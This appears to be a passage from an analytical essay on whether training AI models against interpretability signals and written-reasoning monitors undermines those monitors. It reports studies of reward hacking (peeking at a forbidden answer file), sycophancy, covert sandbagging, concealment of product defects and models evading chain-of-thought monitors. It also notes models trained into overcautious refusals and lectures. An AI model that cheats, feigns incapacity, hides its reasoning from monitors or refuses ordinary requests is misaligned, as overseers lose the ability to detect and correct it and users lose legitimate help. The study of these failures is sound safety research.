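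Their rerun also illustrates a complaint from Nanda's critics about the burden of proof. One commenter worried that companies will assume a useful technique leaves their monitors intact until someone shows otherwise. Libon and colleagues did check, but only a second team found that the old probe had failed, and a company in a hurry might not check at all.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise. Developers could train on interpretability signals if they ran their evaluations on the version of the model from before that training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and made the old one equally available. Auditors would then have a model whose activations nobody had trained against. But the company would have little reason to use the technique for safety, because it could not trust the new version more than the old one, however much better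 the new one behaved.

The proposal's main argument is an analogy with natural selection. A detector removes the bad behaviours it catches, further training for ability produces new ones, and the detector again removes those it catches. After many rounds, the behaviours that remain are the ones it misses. This would happen even if each round did very little damage to the detector.

These experiments don't recreate that process, because nothing in them kept producing harmful behaviour. The drift penalty covered only ordinary requests, so a model could give up harmful answers without losing anything elsewhere. Nanda argues that training takes the path of least resistance, and that a detector is safest when the model has an easier way to do well than by breaking it. Once the researchers had removed the gradient through the score, changing the answers was probably easier than breaking the detector.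 The test would be much harder if the task rewarded the behaviour that the detector penalised.

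## Reward hacking and sycophancy reduced through internal signals

Reward hacking makes that harder test possible, because a model that cheats can earn more reward than one that doesn't. Fel and colleagues set up such a test with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They also used an internal signal to stop a model from becoming more sycophantic while it trained on data with almost no sycophantic answers. In both experiments, methods that only selected or reweighted training examples were unreliable or did little.

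### Number puzzles with a forbidden file

Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had to read some numbers from a file and submit arithmetic expressions that reached the target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, but not the target itself. A second file held the exact target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. A correct solution on the nth attempt earned

reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n

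and a failure earned nothing. A model that peeks can solve the puzzle on its first attempt and earn 1, while an honest model that needs four attempts earns 0.85. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of episodes in which the model peeked rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero.

Fel and colleagues then subtracted an internal score from the reward. They found a direction for cheating in two ways, by fitting a probe to permitted and prohibited file requests and by taking a difference of means between correct and cheating solutions to software tasks. Each episode's reading was the highest value at any token. They compared it with the readings of the other episodes in a group of 32:

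s = (episode's reading − group average) / group standard deviation

new reward = reward − λs

Suppose λ is 0.4, the peeking episode has a reading one standard deviation above average, and the honest one has a reading one standard deviation below. The peeking episode's reward falls from 1 to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the honest one's rises from 0.85 to 0.85 + 0.4 = 1.25, so the honest episode now gets the higher reward.

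In some runs the score came from the model in training, with or without gradients flowing through it. In others it came from a separate frozen model that read the finished episode. This approach builds on *Features as Rewards* (2026), which used internal features to reward a model for making factually correct claims. Every version suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. With a random direction, the model learned to peek as usual, so the suppression depends on which direction is used.

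The researchers also tried deleting the episodes in which the model had peeked and training on the rest, but this worked in only one of three runs. They didn't try the most obvious alternative, subtracting reward whenever the log shows that the model opened the forbidden file. The experiment therefore shows that an internal score can stop this kind of cheating, but it doesn't show that developers need one. Internal scores would be more valuable for cheating that leaves no such record.

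The model could also earn full reward on these puzzles without peeking if it learned that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Nanda expects a detector to be safest under such conditions. A model that can get full reward only by cheating would be under much more pressure to evade the detector.

Timing may also matter, because the researchers made λ smaller when the rewards in a group varied little, and zero when they were all equal. If a model already peeks and succeeds at its first attempt every time, all its rewards are equal and the penalty disappears. Developers would therefore have to apply this version of the method before cheating takes over.

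### From number puzzles to chess

Fel and colleagues next gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with the best move stored in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess in this experiment.

| Training on Countdown | Peeks at the chess answer | Solves the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
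| Penalty from a frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The model learned something broader from the penalty than how to solve Countdown puzzles. It may not have learned to avoid cheating in general, though, because both tasks allow the same kind of cheating, which is opening a file that the model has been told not to open. Part of the rise in honest solving is also automatic, since a puzzle that the model solves after opening the file doesn't count as honest.

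### Can the original probe still recognise cheating?

To test the probes, the researchers ran episodes from the original model through each trained version. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on prohibited and on permitted file requests, where guessing scores 0.5. The original probe started at 0.98. After 150 updates, it scored 0.57 if gradients had flowed through its score and 0.87 to 0.90 otherwise. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

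The harmfulness experiments showed the same pattern, but here the task rewards the bad behaviour. Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so adjusting the threshold may recover some of the lost accuracy.

An important limitation is that the test used examples of cheating by the original model, presumably because the trained models hardly ever peeked. A probe that recognises these examples in a trained model might miss a new kind of cheating that the model learned during training.

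The refitted probe's direction also moved away from the original, with a cosine between the two of 0.53 when gradients flowed through the score and 0.65 to 0.75 in the other versions. Reinforcement learning doesn't always change directions this much. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), three concept directions kept a cosine of at least 0.99 with the base model's directions after training on coding problems, even when the model could cheat. That experiment used different concepts and a different task, so it can't show how much of the movement in Countdown came from the penalty.

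A monitor can also fail as the model's responses get longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes that averaged over a response, or read only its last token, were easy to evade as responses grew during training. If one token has a reading of 10 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.1 in a response of 100 tokens but 0.01 in one of 1,000, although the model cheats equally in both. Taking the highest reading, as Fel and colleagues did, avoids this dilution.

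### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy can be much harder to find in training data than a distinct act such as opening a forbidden file. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO, the preference training described earlier, and 32% afterward.

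Nothing in the data seems to cause this. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of them. About 6% of the preferred answers agree with the user's stated view, a slightly smaller share than among the rejected answers. When Fel and colleagues had a language model search for sycophantic answers, it flagged less than 1% of the data.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. For about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO rewards the student for becoming more like the larger model and less like the smaller one, and the student seems to pick up the larger model's tendency to give in, even though the examples don't show it.

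The strongest evidence for this explanation is that swapping the labels reverses the effect. With the larger model's answers preferred, the student gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues preferred the smaller model's answers instead, this fell to 0.6%. They also trained students on 15 pairs of writers and compared each student's sycophancy with

ln(sycophancy of the preferred writer / sycophancy of the rejected writer)

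This measure is 0 for two equally sycophantic writers and about 3.1 for the original pair. It accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students (R² = 0.76).

Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 examples that a probe-based method had flagged, but this did not reduce sycophancy. Fel and colleagues used a better direction to choose 30,000 examples to remove, and sycophancy fell slightly. These results would be expected if the signal is spread over the whole dataset, since removing the worst examples would then leave most of it in place.

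Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on three other benchmarks, which cover giving up correct answers, echoing opinions and validating people who ask for advice. Its sycophancy scores were already between 60.5% and 83.9% before preference training, which added only 2.2 to 4.0 percentage points. One of these benchmarks resembles Blank and colleagues' test but applies up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, so the model may already have flipped most of its answers before preference training, leaving little room for an increase. A method that acts only during preference training can therefore prevent an increase in sycophancy but may leave a lot of earlier sycophancy in place.

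### Expressing a concept and relying on it

The Countdown penalty targets expression, which is how much a concept appears in a model's activations or output. Hardly any answers in the sycophancy data express sycophancy, so Fel and colleagues instead penalised reliance, which is how much the model's decision depends on the concept.

For example, a model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on it. Someone who reads the application can see that it mentions gender, but not whether the model used this. Someone without access to the model's internals could change the gender and see whether the score changes, but it's much harder to edit an answer so that only its sycophancy changes.

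Let s be the number the model bases its decision on. In preference training, this is how strongly it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. With v as the concept direction, at length 1, and z as the activation, the version that worked best measures reliance as

ν = (change in s for a small step along v) × (amount of v in z)

and adds the average of its square to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

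Suppose z is (3, 1), v is (1, 0), and s is twice the first number plus the second. A small step along v changes s by twice the size of the step, and z contains 3 units of v, so ν is 2 × 3 = 6 and the penalty is 36λ. The model could reduce the penalty to zero by basing s only on the second number. The activation would still be (3, 1), so a probe could still read the concept. But the model could also reduce the penalty to zero by changing the activation to (0, 1), which would remove the concept from the direction the probe reads. Developers therefore can't tell from a penalty of zero whether their probe still works.

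### Preference training without the extra sycophancy

This penalty kept OLMo-3-7B's sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved nearly all the training's improvement on six benchmarks of general ability. It also worked for models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data, penalising individual answers and using inoculation prompts did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. Preventative steering did moderately well. Fel and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods need visible examples of the behaviour.

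This is good evidence that an internal signal can provide control that filtering can't. But the method's success depends on how it measures reliance. Versions that measured it by adding noise along v, or by swapping in the concept value from another example, failed in the same way as filtering.

The researchers also looked for where the penalty had its effect by copying different sets of five neighbouring layers from the model trained with the penalty into one trained without it. The most effective set, close to where the penalty was applied, produced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and hardly changed benchmark scores. In this case, the control measure produced a fairly compact change that people could study.

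The direction itself is harder to interpret. Steering with it could set the share of answers that changed after a challenge anywhere from 0% to 90%. Yet the training text that activated it most looked much like the text that activated a random direction. An AI system that tried to describe this text mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. People could therefore use the direction to control sycophancy without learning from it which parts of the data taught the behaviour.

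The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931 over training, a small loss at level 1. A refitted linear probe scored 1.0 throughout, so there was no loss at level 2. These results come from a single run with the penalty, so they don't show how much the direction would have changed in ordinary preference training.

The test was also easy, because every sycophantic reply used one of five stock sentences, such as "I stand corrected", and every other reply used one of five sentences that defended the original answer. A probe could get a perfect score just by detecting apologies, and it might do much worse on sycophancy without them.

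### Three ways a concept can change under pressure

Fel and colleagues used photographs of birds to study what happens to a concept when training acts on it. They saw one possible result when they erased the background with LEACE, as described earlier. The wider experiment started with about 2,000 images in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the model could fit the labels using the background alone. After ordinary training, it classified only 51.6% of images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

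Researchers estimated a direction for the background from images of 64 birds, each pasted onto both land and water. Penalising reliance on this direction at the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured reliance.

**The concept can move to a new direction.** When the penalty acted on a fixed direction, the model learned to represent the background along another one. When the direction was re-estimated every 50 steps, the penalty followed the change, and accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%. A refitted linear probe (level 2) detects a concept that has moved.

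**The background can disappear from the layer.** With the measure ν from the worked example, the model's average activations for the same kind of bird on land and on water merged. Even a refitted nonlinear probe at that layer then failed. An observer would have to use another layer that still represents the background (level 4) or run a different model on the picture (level 5).

Information about the background can persist in a form that linear probes miss. This happened with LEACE, because the activations for land and water had the same average but still varied around it in different ways. A nonlinear probe (level 3) or a linear probe in a later layer (level 4) can still detect this information.

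Fel and colleagues note that a model might also spread a concept across layers or words, or hide it in more complicated combinations of features, and each would need its own kind of monitor.

Some concepts can disappear from a model without causing problems. A bird classifier, for example, doesn't need to represent the background. But if training removed the concept of harmfulness from a chatbot altogether, it would damage both the monitor and the behaviour developers wanted.

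Developers can reduce this risk by changing how they design the penalty. A simpler version that uses only the first part of ν, the change in s for a small step along v, kept the original direction's AUROC near 1.0. With the full measure, developers can stop training from acting directly on the amount of v in the activation. When Fel and colleagues weakened this direct pressure enough, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training, but above a certain strength the original probe failed abruptly. The same kind of penalty left the concept readable in the sycophancy experiment, so it doesn't always erase what it acts on.

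A modest trade-off remained at the last layer, where the penalties that ruined the original monitor also gave the highest accuracy. At an earlier layer, every reliance penalty kept the original direction's AUROC at 0.98 or above, but worst-group accuracy was lower, between 85.9% and 93.8%. A developer who needed both control and monitoring might reasonably accept a few points less accuracy.

Interpretability also helped the researchers decide what to penalise. Chest drains are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model trained to diagnose the condition from X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead. An AI agent examined 120 sparse autoencoder features and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis, without being told about drains. In several versions, penalising the model's reliance on these features raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.3% to about 56% or more,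 which matches the result of training on balanced data. But each group in the test had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### Small models, short runs and a company with a stake in the result

The language models in these experiments have 7 to 32 billion parameters. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the journalist Harry Booth writes that they are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel told him that Goodfire is betting that larger models will have cleaner representations of concepts. That would make the signals easier to read, but a larger model may also have more room to store a concept in several ways. Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether their mostly favourable monitoring results will hold for frontier models.

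Goodfire also has a lot to gain. Booth reports that it raised $150 million in February 2026 and rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. Naomi Saphra, the outside researcher who told him that the work "could be a breakthrough", is thanked in the paper for commenting on the manuscript. Goodfire has released code, which should make independent checks easier. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire leaders Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath acknowledge that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

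The short training runs may be the most serious limitation, because longer runs of the harmfulness experiment went worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC in Mistral had fallen to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A refitted probe still scored at least 0.83.

When a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward, the original probe still worked as a monitor, keeping an AUROC of about 0.85 even after 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. But the models became much less useful. Their answers deteriorated into long moral lectures or strings of refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless. Mistral answered only 40% of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts, and Llama 58%.

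## When pressure on a model makes its written reasoning less informative

The best evidence for a trade-off between controllability and interpretability comes from models' written reasoning rather than their activations. People can read a chain of thought without a probe or a dictionary of features, but developers can easily make it less informative. OpenAI's 2025 result on "bad thoughts" showed that penalising objectionable reasoning can remove it from the text while the misbehaviour continues.

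Penalties aren't the only possible cause of less informative reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed less than its predecessor's did. Its researchers attributed this to the model's greater ability rather than to pressure on its reasoning. Such losses support the trade-off claim only to the extent that attempts to control models cause them.

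### Why written reasoning can reveal intentions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a chain of thought. One is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. Information in a transformer passes from earlier layers to later ones and never back, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as text and reads it again.

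Suppose a toy model has four layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation. It can solve a four-step problem by writing only the answer. A 12-step problem takes three passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least two intermediate results. If the most dangerous plans need many steps, a model can't carry them out without writing down some of its intermediate reasoning.

The other reason is that models often write down thoughts out of habit, including incriminating ones such as "Let's hack", when they could have kept them in their activations. Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards only the result, so it gives a model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable.

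Neither reason is a guarantee. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, though learning to write from human text makes this unlikely by default. It could write down the innocent steps and do the incriminating one in its activations. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and a model could change what it writes down once it learns that somebody is reading.

### How to score a monitor

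As with probes, the answer depends on the detector. OpenAI uses three kinds of monitor, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary that quotes the company's documentation at length. One receives the prompt and the reasoning, another receives the prompt and the model's actions, and a full-context monitor receives everything. A monitor's recall is the share of misbehaviour it detects.

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and is useless. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations of December 2025 used a measure that also counts false alarms. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define it as

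g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

In a typical test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning when the hint affected the answer. The monitor's score is the share of affected answers it flags multiplied by the share of unaffected answers it doesn't flag. Suppose the hint changed 100 answers and did not change another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the changed answers and 10 of the unchanged ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags answers by coin toss scores about 0.25.

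### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy in a test environment. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt also mentioned that such a monitor was watching, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught far fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings it wrote none. A monitor with full context still caught every attack, because it could see what Astra did.

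A model can hide misbehavior more easily when it takes no visibly suspicious action. OpenAI told both models to deliberately answer some questions about dangerous subjects wrongly (called sandbagging), and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to conceal the sandbagging, their results differed greatly. The table shows this result and others from tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

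| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors caught from the reasoning, when told to hide them | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

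OpenAI tested how well models follow instructions about their reasoning on a set of more than 13,000 tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Its figures cover chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. OpenAI calls the ability to follow these instructions "CoT controllability", which means the model's control over its own text, not people's control over the model.

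A model that follows a person's instructions about its written reasoning is more controllable in that respect, but it can also more easily hide something when told to. This trade-off is small but real. OpenAI had previously welcomed models' difficulty controlling their written reasoning, in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

Prompting seems to work only in one direction. OpenAI got less informative reasoning from Astra by asking for it, but asking for more informative reasoning didn't help.

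Some of the weakness isn't new. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on the same questions, even when the models weren't told to hide them. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly sandbagged.

The results are more reassuring for long reasoning. OpenAI gave the models secret maths problems to solve alongside a programming task, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but the full-context monitor always noticed. Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity predicts this, and OpenAI takes it as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

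*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a harmful task can require written reasoning without requiring *incriminating* written reasoning. Someone plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only things like train times. I think this objection is right. The maths test doesn't answer it, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which any useful note would have contained.

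In most of these experiments, the model was told to misbehave or to evade a monitor, so the results measure Astra's capabilities more than its tendencies. OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

If a monitor flags misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, the number of flags is harder to compare across models. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90% of cases. Another misbehaves 75 times, but its reasoning reveals less, so the monitor catches 60%. The second model gets half as many flags as the first, 45 instead of 90, although it misbehaves only a quarter less often.

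### Penalties on the reasoning itself

The evidence is clearest for direct pressure, because researchers can apply it in an experiment and measure the effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They kept a version that cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. The monitor's g-mean² works out to about 0.01. They chose this version because it concealed its cheating, so the result shows an extreme case rather than a typical one.

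A penalty can make a model's written reasoning less informative even when it doesn't target any particular content. Companies like short reasoning because it costs less to run, but a penalty on length encourages a model to leave out steps. To measure this, Anwar and colleagues had a judge model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer, and on legibility, which is whether a person could follow it.

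monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

A perfectly clear text that omits half of what matters might score 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, for a combined score of 2.8. After 200 steps of training for shorter reasoning, the average combined score for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader test.

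Both control measures made the reasoning less informative, as the trade-off claim predicts. They did very different amounts of damage, although the two scales aren't comparable. Training a model to be brief removes some useful information by accident, while training it to evade a monitor rewards it for removing the information the monitor needs.

### Pressure through the answer

Developers can put pressure on a model's reasoning even if they don't score it. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Human raters might also see the reasoning and let it influence their opinion of the answer. Korbak and colleagues share Mowshowitz's concern that closing the loopholes a monitor finds could, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

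Training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less informative, and Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this effect spread to tasks outside the training. These findings show that output training can have this effect, but not how much it matters in a leading model. Korbak and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how much pressure of either kind a chain of thought can take before its monitorability falls significantly.

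That uncertainty is a problem for a strict version of the trade-off claim. All useful training rewards some kind of output, so if indirect pressure generally made written reasoning much less informative, almost any post-training would make models harder to monitor. The evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning is much more mixed.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

During reinforcement learning, companies often use a language model to grade each attempt. If the grader can see the reasoning, it may mark an attempt down for an alarming sentence, even when instructed to judge only the result. A developer could then penalise "bad thoughts" without meaning to.

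Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic made the same mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI investigated its mistake and presented evidence that it had not harmed monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests that Anthropic's mistake might explain why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. This is a reasonable guess, but the two companies' models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

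Accidentally showing a model's reasoning to a grader during training is the best-documented form of this pressure, though the evidence that it makes the reasoning less informative is the weakest. A company can check its logs to find out what a grader saw, but to measure the effect it would need to repeat an expensive training run without the mistake.

### Solving more without writing

A model can also become harder to monitor because it needs to write less, even without any penalty. For example, the toy model could solve the whole 12-step problem without notes if it had 12 layers instead of four.

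UK AISI's maths results suggest a large change of this kind. Without any written reasoning, the problems Astra solved half the time take humans more than eight times as long as those Sol solved half the time. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. It also didn't test whether Astra uses unwritten reasoning to evade monitors.

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, now speaks about Astra as an OpenAI researcher. In a statement reprinted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, he attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture.

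According to the commentary, ability explains much of the decline but probably not all of it. By its estimate, Astra's general ability would imply a figure of five to nine minutes on the maths test, but the actual figure was 30.9. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, but Astra's control increased during training. Monitorability also fell most on tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. A general improvement in ability wouldn't necessarily produce that pattern, though it could if those tests needed less written reasoning.

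Astra's architecture may also have made its written reasoning less informative. Astra reportedly uses a small amount of recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers more than once before writing the next token. If the toy model ran its four layers twice, it could do eight steps between notes, and it would write down one intermediate result instead of two on the 12-step problem. OpenAI believes the effect on Astra has been minimal. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

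A model's training text can also make its written reasoning less informative. That text may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. In a reproduction of an earlier experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then on documents that described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the training did not reward or penalize the model's reasoning. The model still learned to make its strategy harder to see. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

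If greater ability is the main cause, Astra isn't a good example of the trade-off between control and interpretability, because the decline would have occurred even without any attempt to control the model. That would be worse for monitoring, however, because developers can stop penalising reasoning but are unlikely to stop making models more capable.

The trend has continued since Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, though monitors that also see its actions can still catch the sabotage and escape attempts tested.

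Anthropic's remarks on Claude Mythos 5.2 are less specific. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz says the company found stronger covert abilities than in earlier models, but not strong enough to overturn its safety case. He worries that comparing each model only with the last makes it easy to dismiss a long series of small changes. Stronger covert abilities don't necessarily mean less informative reasoning, so this finding adds little to the evidence from Astra.

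### When reinforcement learning helps

Training on outputs can also make reasoning *more* informative. Researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning, even though nobody rewards it. To test how general this is, Xiong and colleagues trained two small models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) on different kinds of tasks, rewarding only correct answers and format. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and several kinds of test questions.

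| Training tasks | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best result from the first 300 steps, so they partly reflect luck. But the differences between tasks are large. Training on science even made the larger model's reasoning less informative in some tests, including one for sandbagging.

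Instruction-following data helped even when it came late. Models first trained on the other tasks and then on following instructions reached peaks of 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for models that never had this stage. The extra stage also meant more training, which may account for part of the difference.

This is a good counterexample to the trade-off claim, since following instructions is central to controllability. It also complicates the lesson from Astra, because the ability to follow instructions can make a model's reasoning more informative in ordinary use but also easier to disguise when the model is told to do so.

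Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's ability and its monitorability, with more capable versions being more monitorable in some settings and less in others. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence automatically causes the decline in monitorability. However, the models they studied were small and can do little without writing out their reasoning, so the finding may not apply to the jump from Sol to Astra.

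Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt. They don't find that the answer came to depend more on the reasoning. A model that pays more attention to the prompt might mention a hint more often. That helps the monitor in this test, but it wouldn't necessarily expose a plan that isn't in the prompt.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

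Anwar and colleagues tried to raise monitorability on purpose. They didn't reward the model for pleasing a monitor, because earlier attempts at this had produced limited and inconsistent gains. Their reward instead measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about what the model will do next. For one prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. Apart from an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

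reward = ln P(answer | its own reasoning) − ln(average of P(answer | each chain of thought))

Suppose the model writes two chains of thought and the first leads to the answer "refund". If "refund" has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain and 0.2 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both chains are so vague that "refund" has a probability of 0.5 after either, the reward is zero.

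A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, which is also a risk with tools that describe activations in words. To discourage this, the method also limits how much the model's answers can differ from the original model's when both are given the same chain of thought. Training also focuses on the least informative reasoning, so the model can't do well just by improving reasoning that is already clear.

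They first applied it to the model that had learned to evade its monitor on programming tasks.

| | Cheats | Solves the task properly | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method reduced cheating by more than two thirds and made the remaining cheating much easier to detect, though the monitor still missed most of it. The version without the limit solved far fewer tasks and set off many more false alarms, yet it scored higher on g-mean², at about 0.44 compared with 0.36 for the full method. This is a good reason not to choose a model by a single measure of monitorability.

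The method also helped with the other kinds of damage. In the customer-support model, the monitor caught 93.1% of denials, up from 39.5%, and denials fell by more than half. In the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

Perhaps more importantly, the training method also made undamaged models safer and their written reasoning and activations easier to monitor. In a test of harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. The balanced accuracy of two monitors that read the reasoning rose by about 10 points, and that of a linear probe on the activations rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

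Part of the improvement came from changes in the model's behaviour rather than from greater openness about it. In the programming experiment, the model produced more correct solutions mainly because it chose lines of reasoning that already led to correct code, so the method can't yet separate better monitorability from changes in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues also damaged their test models deliberately. They haven't shown that the method works on a leading model whose reasoning has deteriorated on its own, or that the gains survive further training under pressure to evade a monitor.

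These results show that training directly on the reasoning can leave it informative, depending largely on what the training rewards. A model can avoid a penalty for alarming sentences by leaving them out, but rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer encourages the model to write down whatever determines that answer.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI tries to protect the chain of thought by not showing it to the graders that determine rewards, so it treated the exposure described above as a mistake. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving this kind of monitorability a core research goal.

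Grading only a model's answers gives developers less control over how it reasons. A grader that sees only the answers can't reward the model for having the right reasons, a point Nanda also makes in arguing for training on internals. It must also give full marks to a right answer reached through a bad argument. Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to check. They suggest that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in alignment, and warn that an unconditional promise not to supervise the reasoning could rule out such methods.

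This is the most practical form of the trade-off, because OpenAI gives up a way of controlling the model to keep a way of reading it. I think the choice is sensible for now, because developers know that penalties can hide misbehaviour, while the benefits of supervising reasoning are still mostly speculative. A reward like Anwar and colleagues' may also avoid some of the conflict, since it acts on the reasoning without a grader judging its content.

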